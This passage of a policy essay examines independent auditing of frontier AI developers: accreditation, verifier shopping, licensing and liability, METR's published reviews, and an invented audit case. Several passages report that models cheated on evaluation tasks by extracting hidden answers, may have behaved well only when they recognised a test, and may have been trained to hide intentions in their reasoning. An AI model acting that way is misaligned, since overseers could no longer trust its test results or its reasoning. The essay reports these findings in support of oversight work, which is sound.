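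The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a start. This voluntary standard sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and what it discloses. A developer can write AEF-1 into a contract today, and a reader can check a report against it. Its weakness is that the Forum's members are evaluators who have written rules for themselves. They can embarrass a member that breaks the rules, but they can't bar anyone from the market. Before 2002, large accounting firms relied on a similar arrangement, reviewing one another's work, and it did not prevent Andersen's audit failures.

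An accreditation body would oversee the evaluators. Brown would set one up before anything else, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities, so that a firm could be approved to test only for biological risks. That suits a field in which few firms can do everything. But an accreditor that checks a firm once and then collects an annual fee has a reason to keep the firm as a customer. It would need to inspect firms regularly and have income that doesn't depend on approving them.

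An overseer could begin with checks that don't depend on an agreed theory of AI safety. Inspectors could check that the people named in a report worked the hours it claims, that the auditor tested the version of the model the report describes, and that the auditor recorded every change the developer requested. They could also compare declared conflicts of interest with employment records. They could wait to judge whether a safeguard was "adequate" until the standards are better.

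### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Supporters of independent verification organisations want several of them to compete for developers' business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which developers choose to take part in return for a trusted mark and legal clarity. The idea goes back at least to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

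The usual objection is that developers will pick the most lenient verifier. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that verifiers will have reputations to protect and that the government can revoke the licence of one that does "biased or shoddy work". The point about licences is much stronger than the one about reputation, because a verifier can also build a reputation for being quick, cheap and undemanding.

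The threat of revocation should deter a verifier from ignoring an obvious danger, but it does less about honest disagreement between verifiers. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and each verifier has a 20% chance of sincerely judging them good enough. If an official assigns a verifier at random, the developer has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can consult several verifiers before choosing one, and they judge independently, its chance of finding one that will pass it is 49% with three verifiers and 67% with five. None of these verifiers has done biased or shoddy work, so there are no grounds for revoking a licence.

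Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when few other verifiers could take over the work. The law should therefore allow smaller penalties, such as a fine, a one-year ban on taking new clients, or a ban on the person who led the assessment.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop developers shopping around. Rules on changing auditors would help too. A US-listed company that changes its auditor must tell the SEC and describe any recent disagreement with the old auditor, which then states in writing whether it accepts that account. A developer could be required to do the same for every verifier it dismisses, and also to name those it approached but did not hire.

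An overseer could give every verifier the same invented case each year, with a framework, some test results and a few interview notes, and publish how each one judged it. There are so few developers that comparing verifiers' pass rates would teach the overseer little. A verifier that passed a case everyone else failed would have to explain why. The exercise would show officials and readers which verifiers are lenient even when no client's money is at stake, though not how they behave when it is.

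### Whether the federal office could do the job

The FRONTIER Act's whole licensing system depends on the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the bill creates the post only in its list of definitions. It authorises no money for an office and gives no special hiring powers.

An earlier draft of the legislation was more generous. Daniel King notes that it gave verification duties to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorised $100 million a year for it through 2029. King thinks the center can supply good testing methods without being the regulator, and he wants Congress to invest heavily in it. That would help, but the licensing office would still need someone who can tell whether a verifier used the methods properly.

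An inspection office would not need many inspectors. Suppose each of the six companies in the White House accord had two assessments a year, each taking 120 person-months, and that inspecting an assessment took a tenth as much work as doing it. The office would need 144 person-months a year, or about 14 inspectors if each worked ten months a year. At $600,000 per inspector, that would cost under $9 million a year. The PCAOB spends far more because it issues over 150 inspection reports a year.

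Hiring them would be the hard part, because about ten of the 14 would need frontier expertise and the estimated private pool is only 80 people. Ordinary federal salaries can't match what evaluators pay, let alone what developers pay. An office with nobody able to judge a test might check only that verifiers had filed the right forms, and its licences could do harm by making weak verifiers look official. Congress should therefore settle the office's budget and pay scale before the duty to use a licensed verifier begins.

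### What lawsuits can add

Finally, the threat of being sued could discipline auditors. Fathom describes the law as almost entirely unresolved when a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. The developer, the business using the system or the evaluator might have to pay. Brown wants specialised insurance for auditors, and Chowdhury wants legal protection for independent evaluators. Both would benefit from what they ask for, but a small firm has good reason to refuse to vouch for a system that might do billions of dollars of damage.

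The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give licensed verifiers near-complete immunity. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower "safe harbor" that protects auditors only if they follow established good practice. This is the better rule because it would protect auditors who make honest mistakes but not those who skip the work. However, it depends on someone having written down what good practice is.

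Lawsuits alone would still be a weak deterrent. In a hypothetical case, an auditor can save $2 million by leaving out a test, which adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that causes $10 billion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 million. If the law caps the auditor's liability at $200 million, the auditor's expected loss is only $200,000, so it still saves money by leaving out the test. Removing the cap would change little if the firm had less than $200 million to lose. But if inspectors had a 20% chance of noticing the missing test, and the fine were $15 million, the auditor would expect to lose $3 million. Running the test would then be cheaper, and inspectors could discover an omission before it led to a disaster.

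## Judging a single audit: a worked case

Nobody yet inspects AI auditors, so outsiders have to judge most reports by reading them closely. Two assessments that METR published in 2026, one of an Anthropic report and one of an OpenAI model, show how much a reader can learn this way. Both are much narrower than an audit of a company, but they disclose more about the terms they were done under than most outside testing does.

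### Two published assessments

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) evaluated Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. In June, METR (2026) assessed what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

| | Anthropic's sabotage report | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
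| Access | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | The final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire |
| Scope | Whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims | Mainly the model's abilities |
| Control of the text | Anthropic could redact it or veto publication | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
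| Staff conflicts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Unresolved disagreements | Two major, many minor | None with OpenAI, but METR did not trust its own main measurement |

A separate document answers the payment row. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for this work, although developers give it free access and computing. METR promises to disclose conflicts of interest it can't remove, so silence about them should mean that it found none. But silence could also mean that nobody checked, so a sentence about conflicts in each report would be better.

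METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its doubts about the evidence matter as much as its conclusion. METR thought Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in safety tests because the model recognised them as tests. It also found little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

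METR added that its confidence came partly from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, so the review supports the decision less strongly than its conclusion suggests.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the earlier one to readers (METR, 2026). Publishing both lets readers see whether the developer fixed a problem or the evaluator merely stopped mentioning it. But METR had already dropped several other issues because of private answers from Anthropic that readers can't check.

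The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment was limited in a different way. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on long-term trends and on test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgment may well be right, but METR's own tests could not support it alone.

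### Terms that outsiders seldom see

METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol assessment as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows where such a power can come from. It includes excerpts from contracts with outside testers, under which:

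- The tester may publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing.
- Whatever the tester creates or discovers by using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information.
- A model counts as unreleased if the public still can't use it on the proposed publication date.
- The terms of the contract are themselves confidential.

Together, the second and third terms could stop a tester from warning the public about a dangerous model before its release, when a warning would be most useful. If OpenAI used a model only internally, the tester's findings could stay secret much longer. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. The last term could stop a tester from telling readers about the other three unless OpenAI agreed.

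OpenAI and METR describe the approval process differently. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. A developer can object to much more when it also checks for accuracy, since it can call almost any criticism inaccurate. The published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, so METR was relying on OpenAI's goodwill.

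OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, but some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for the market rate and removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. A reader therefore can't assume that an evaluator was or wasn't paid.

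Readers should also look for the evaluator's own report. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. It sometimes summarized an evaluator's findings itself, though it showed the evaluator the summary first.

Anthropic's terms have become clearer, but that doesn't guarantee more evidence. After the Opus 4.6 review, METR wanted developers to be able to redact sensitive material but not to have a general veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic could redact non-public information, and that METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic then redacted most of the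 evidence METR had found most informative.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Readers know how much work METR did and what it concluded, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

### An invented engagement

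Suppose Tarn, an AI developer, hires Fennick, a 30-person audit firm, to check its internal access controls. Fennick must find out who can copy the weights of unreleased models, who can switch off a safety filter, and how quickly former employees lose their accounts. Both companies are invented, and every number in this example is illustrative.

| Subject | What Fennick discloses |
|---|---|
| Fee | $2.4 million for 18 person-months of work |
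| Share of revenue | 20% of Fennick's $12 million a year |
| Earlier consulting | $900,000 last year, to design the system Tarn's staff use to request access |
| Staff shares | One of the six team members owns $400,000 of Tarn's shares |
| Recent hire | Another left Tarn's office IT team five months ago |
| Skills | All six know corporate login systems; none has run an AI training cluster |
| Access | Full access to office systems; for the training cluster, only documents and log extracts that Tarn selects |
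| Control of the text | Tarn must approve the report for "confidentiality and accuracy" |

The scope is reasonable if Tarn describes the result as a check of access controls. If Tarn's press release calls the work an independent safety audit, readers should ignore the label. Eighteen person-months looks like enough time.

Fennick's dependence on Tarn is a moderate concern. Tarn's fees support about six of Fennick's 30 staff. Few small specialists could meet the usual limit of 10% or 15% of fees from one client, so it matters more whether Tarn can end the contract after an unfavorable report.

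The consulting is a bigger problem than you would expect from its price, because Fennick would be reviewing its own work. Another firm should test the request system.

The two staff conflicts need different treatment. The shareholder should leave the team, since five other people have the same skills. The former Tarn employee could stay to guide the team through the office accounts, without choosing samples or judging results.

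The limits on skill and access are the most serious because they apply to the training cluster, which holds the weights. Fennick's team can't examine the cluster directly, Tarn chooses which logs they see, and they might not recognise a problem if they saw one. As it stands, the engagement could produce reasonable evidence about office accounts but very little about whether someone could steal a model.

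### Putting numbers on it

Suppose Tarn has one serious weakness, which lets someone using an automated program's login copy the weights without setting off an alarm. There is a 40% chance the weakness is in the office systems, where Fennick would find it 60% of the time, and a 60% chance it is in the training cluster, where Fennick would find it 10% of the time.

chance of finding it = (40% × 60%) + (60% × 10%) = 30%

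If Fennick finds the weakness, there is a 75% chance that its lead auditor describes it plainly in the draft. If so, there is a 60% chance that the version Tarn approves still has a description outsiders can understand.

chance of reporting it = 75% × 60% = 45%

Multiplying the two probabilities, as in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, gives a 13.5% chance that outsiders would learn of the weakness. The next table shows the effect of changing one safeguard at a time.

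| Change | Assumed effect | Found | Reported | Public learns, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 45% | 135 |
| Both conflicted people leave the team | Finding in office systems falls to 55%; plain drafting rises to 80% | 28% | 48% | 134 |
| Tarn commits to three years at a fixed fee | Plain drafting rises to 85% | 30% | 51% | 153 |
| Two cluster specialists join | Finding in the cluster rises to 20% | 36% | 45% | 162 |
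| Another firm tests the request system | Finding in office systems rises to 70%; plain drafting to 80% | 34% | 48% | 163 |
| Fennick can examine the cluster and choose its own logs | Finding in the cluster rises to 30% | 42% | 45% | 189 |
| Tarn may remove only secrets, and Fennick says what is missing | Survival of the text rises to 95% | 30% | 71% | 214 |

Removing both conflicted people achieves nothing in this example, because the team loses their useful knowledge along with their conflicts. If only the shareholder left and the former employee stayed as a guide, the total might be 144, which is still a small gain, although outsiders would probably trust the report more.

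Using specialists and granting cluster access together adds more cases than the sum of their separate effects. Specialists alone add 27 cases and access alone adds 54. If specialists with full access would find 60% of weaknesses in the cluster, the two changes together add 135, because the specialists could see the systems they understand. Adding the limit on Tarn's editing would bring the total to about 43%.

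The best single change depends on what is wrong with the engagement. One column of the next table keeps the original assumptions, and each of the other columns changes one assumption. In the "harmless approval" column, Tarn already leaves findings alone 95% of the time, much as METR says OpenAI did. In the "fearful lead" column, the lead auditor is so worried about losing Tarn that only 20% of findings reach the draft in plain words, and a three-year contract raises this to 70%.

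| Change | Original assumptions | Harmless approval | Fearful lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 214 | 36 |
| Cluster access | 189 | **299** | 50 |
| Limit on Tarn's editing | **214** | 214 | 57 |
| Three-year contract | 153 | 242 | **126** |

Outsiders can't measure these probabilities, but some evidence can show which column is closest. A record of what changed between the draft and final reports would show how Tarn used its approval power. A history of clients staying with Fennick after critical reports would suggest that its leads aren't very fearful. If both look good, the buyer should focus on access.

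A clean report from the original engagement is only weak evidence that Tarn has no serious weakness. An insurer that thought Tarn had a 50% chance of one should lower its estimate to about 46%, assuming Fennick never raises a false alarm. If the engagement had included the specialists, cluster access and limit on editing, a clean report would lower the estimate from 50% to about 36%.

### Warning signs in a report

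A reader can check for several problems without any technical knowledge:

- The report doesn't explain who could edit the text or stop its publication. Without this, a reader can't tell what the absence of criticism means.
- It lists what the auditor examined but not what the auditor asked to see and didn't get.
- The conclusion relies on figures the auditor couldn't verify. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator admitted that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into its newer models.
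- The auditor spoke to very few people, or only to people the company chose. For the same review, Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff too, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published.
- The report covers redactions but not evidence that the developer left out from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to comment on, yet METR (2026) noted that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.
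- It gives no names, hours or conflicts of interest for the people who did the work. A report that claims to follow AEF-1 should at least disclose the conflicts.
- The developer's announcement quotes the verdict without its qualifications. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought that they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

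Several of these examples come from METR because it disclosed the limits itself, which is a point in its favour. A report that labels a figure as unverified is more trustworthy than one that uses the same figure without comment. Asking the auditor can also help. After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato replied to a reader's online comment with a list of what METR had redacted.

### What no report would reveal

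Even a reader who checks everything sees only the published assessments. METR (2026) explains that when it works with unreleased models, it tells only the researchers directly involved which developer it is working with. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also keeps outsiders from counting any assessments that a developer blocked or ended early. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report while the work was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Other developers could easily do the same.

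A report also can't reveal evidence that the auditor didn't know about. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained its models to hide bad intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted the first answer, its review would have looked just as thorough.

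A report also would not reveal that the lead auditor was hoping for a job at the developer, or had left out a test because it might cause trouble, but someone inside either organisation might know. METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised concerns about the 2025 report, and Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in relation to sabotage. That answer would leave out any employee who distrusted the company's own reporting channel, so the auditor should also give the developer's staff a way to contact the auditor directly.
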